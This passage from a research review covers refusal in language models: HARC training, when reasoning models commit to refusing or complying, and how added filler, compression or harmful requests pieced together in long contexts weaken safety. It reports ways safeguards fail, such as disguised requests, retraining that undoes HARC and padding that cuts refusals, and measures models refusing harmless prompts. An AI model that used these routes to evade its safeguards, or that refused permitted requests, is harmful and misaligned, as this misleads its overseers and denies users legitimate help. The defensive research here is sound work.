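Preference training gave Llama a slightly lower rate of harmful answers than HARC, but it also made the model refuse almost half of the harmless prompts in XSTest. HARC made both models much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Sensitivity (d'), calculated from the first two columns, rose from 1.4 to 3.1 for Llama and from 1.0 to 3.1 for Qwen. Training on example refusals raised it only to 1.7 for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen. HARC's only setback was on CoCoNot, where Llama refused slightly more harmless prompts than before.

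Linking the two directions may not account for all of the improvement. HARC also includes a term that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones, which training on example refusals lacked. That term alone could prevent many unnecessary refusals.

HARC also depends on the harm registering on at least one of the two directions. One type of disguised request barely registered on either, and HARC lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers to those requests only from 35% to 29%. If filler weakened the harmfulness signal in the same way, HARC would have little signal to use. The researchers didn't test HARC against attackers who knew about it, and they found that someone able to retrain the model could undo it.

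### Whether thinking first helps

Reasoning before answering might help a model catch harm that it would otherwise let through, but it could also lead the model to comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Three studies of small open models have examined at what point a model settles on refusing or complying, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

#### Different reasoning, different outcomes

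Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four models 1,946 prompts that ranged from borderline to clearly harmful. For each prompt they generated five separate pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. Answers that followed the same reasoning varied much less than answers to the same prompt overall, so the reasoning influences refusal, not just the prompt.

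They then took the 32 prompts per model where the reasoning made the most difference, and regenerated the rest of the text from successive sentences in the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. Of two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, one could lead to compliance almost every time and the other to refusal every time. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

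The difference may come from training. DeepSeek's model learned to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules. But the two models also differ in size, so we can't tell from this comparison whether training is the cause.

#### A drop at the end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's state and applied it at every token. In models that often gave harmful answers, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a drop the researchers call the refusal cliff. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning had little or no cliff. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often.

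Yin and colleagues trained models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. This cut harmful answers on one test from 32% to 5% in one model and from 31% to 3% in another. Training on the full set cut them to 2.5% and 1%. Choosing examples by the size of the drop may have helped, but the main results don't include a comparison with 700 random examples, which might have worked nearly as well.

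The probe's high score before the cliff may also measure harm more than refusal. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. Harm and refusal always appeared together in these examples, so the probe couldn't learn to tell them apart.

#### An outcome that is readable before the reasoning

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the internal state at the first reasoning token in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state.

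Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. Some reasoning appeared to weigh both sides by changing stance, but 71% to 92% of these changes had no significant effect on the final answer.

Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning turned on and off. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same usual outcome either way. Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three became more compliant with both, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both.

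Adding safety reminders to the reasoning didn't solve the problem. One kind of reminder lowered Olmo's rate of harmful answers from 71% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 49%. This adds to the doubt about LongSafety's reminders, which looked very effective in a test of only harmful instructions.

Training had similar drawbacks. A method called ThinkSafe lowered Qwen's harmful answers from 87% to 31% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 45%. Sensitivity (d') rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6, while the criterion (c) fell from 1.3 to −0.2, so most of the change came from Qwen refusing both kinds of request more readily.

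#### How far the three studies agree

The first and third studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both found that the outcome is usually fixed early. An accuracy of 76% to 88% means that the first state doesn't determine the outcome in a sizeable minority of cases, and Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts of that kind for their closer analysis. The gradual change in GPT-OSS-20B may be typical only of those prompts, since Ri and colleagues found that the outcome was fixed early in the same model when they averaged over all prompts.

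The refusal cliff is harder to reconcile with these findings, because it suggests a change at the last moment. Part of the explanation is that the studies used different models, and Phi-4-Reasoning, which Ri and colleagues tested, had almost no cliff. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did have one, and its first sentence of reasoning often settled the outcome. If the model was already going to comply, the probe's high score through the rest of the reasoning can't have been tracking that decision. The score makes more sense if the probe was partly detecting the model's recognition of harm, which continued even as the model worked towards a harmful answer.

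More reasoning made all of these small models except GPT-OSS-20B less likely to refuse. None of the three studies tested the much larger commercial models that most people use.

### What harmless text does to the signal

Nearly all of this research used short prompts, so it shows that a model can recognise harm without refusing, but not that distractor text causes this. Chen and colleagues separated the effect of dilution from that of length only in safety classifiers, and Hadeliya and colleagues measured only models' behaviour as padding increased.

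*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tracked an internal signal as the context changed, but it compressed prompts instead of adding filler. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, harmful prompts normally produced a strong signal along the refusal direction. After compression, the signal was close to that for prompts the models don't refuse, even though the compressed version preserved the meaning. Changing how a prompt is presented to the model can therefore remove the refusal signal. The experiment didn't measure harmfulness separately, so the models may still have recognised the prompts as harmful.

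*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) varied the length of the context but measured only the model's answers. It placed 100 harmful requests in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, either stating them openly or leaving the model to piece them together. The table gives the percentage of cases handled safely.

| | No added context | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
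| GPT-OSS-20B, stated openly | 98 | 88 | 92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, pieced together | 89 | 73 | 65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, stated openly | 97 | 95 | 91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, pieced together | 92 | 77 | 69 |

Longer context reduced safety much more when the models had to infer the request. In the unsafe cases, they had presumably worked out what the user wanted, because they couldn't have carried out the request otherwise. They then failed either to judge it harmful or to act on that judgment. Someone who answers "two" to the Moses question likewise knows that Noah, not Moses, took the animals on the ark, but doesn't use that knowledge.

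Filler placed after a request can't change the model's internal state at the request's last word, because a model computes that state only from the text up to that point. Any sign of harm in that state is just as strong with 200,000 tokens after it as with none. Grok 4 Fast refused far less often when Hadeliya and colleagues put random tokens after the task. If Grok works like a standard language model, the drop in refusals must come from what it computed after the task's last word.

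Even then, there are two possible causes. Attention may have carried too little information about the harm to the end of the prompt, or the information may have arrived without producing a refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found in short prompts. Splitting the text or sharpening attention might help with the first, while training like HARC's is better suited to the second.

Researchers could tell them apart by adding filler after a harmful request, then measuring the harmfulness signal at the last word of the filler and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. They would need to do the same with a harmless request, because Ronchetti found that states at the last token drift as texts get longer. Without that control, a direction found in short prompts could appear to weaken in long ones even if the model recognised the harm just as well.
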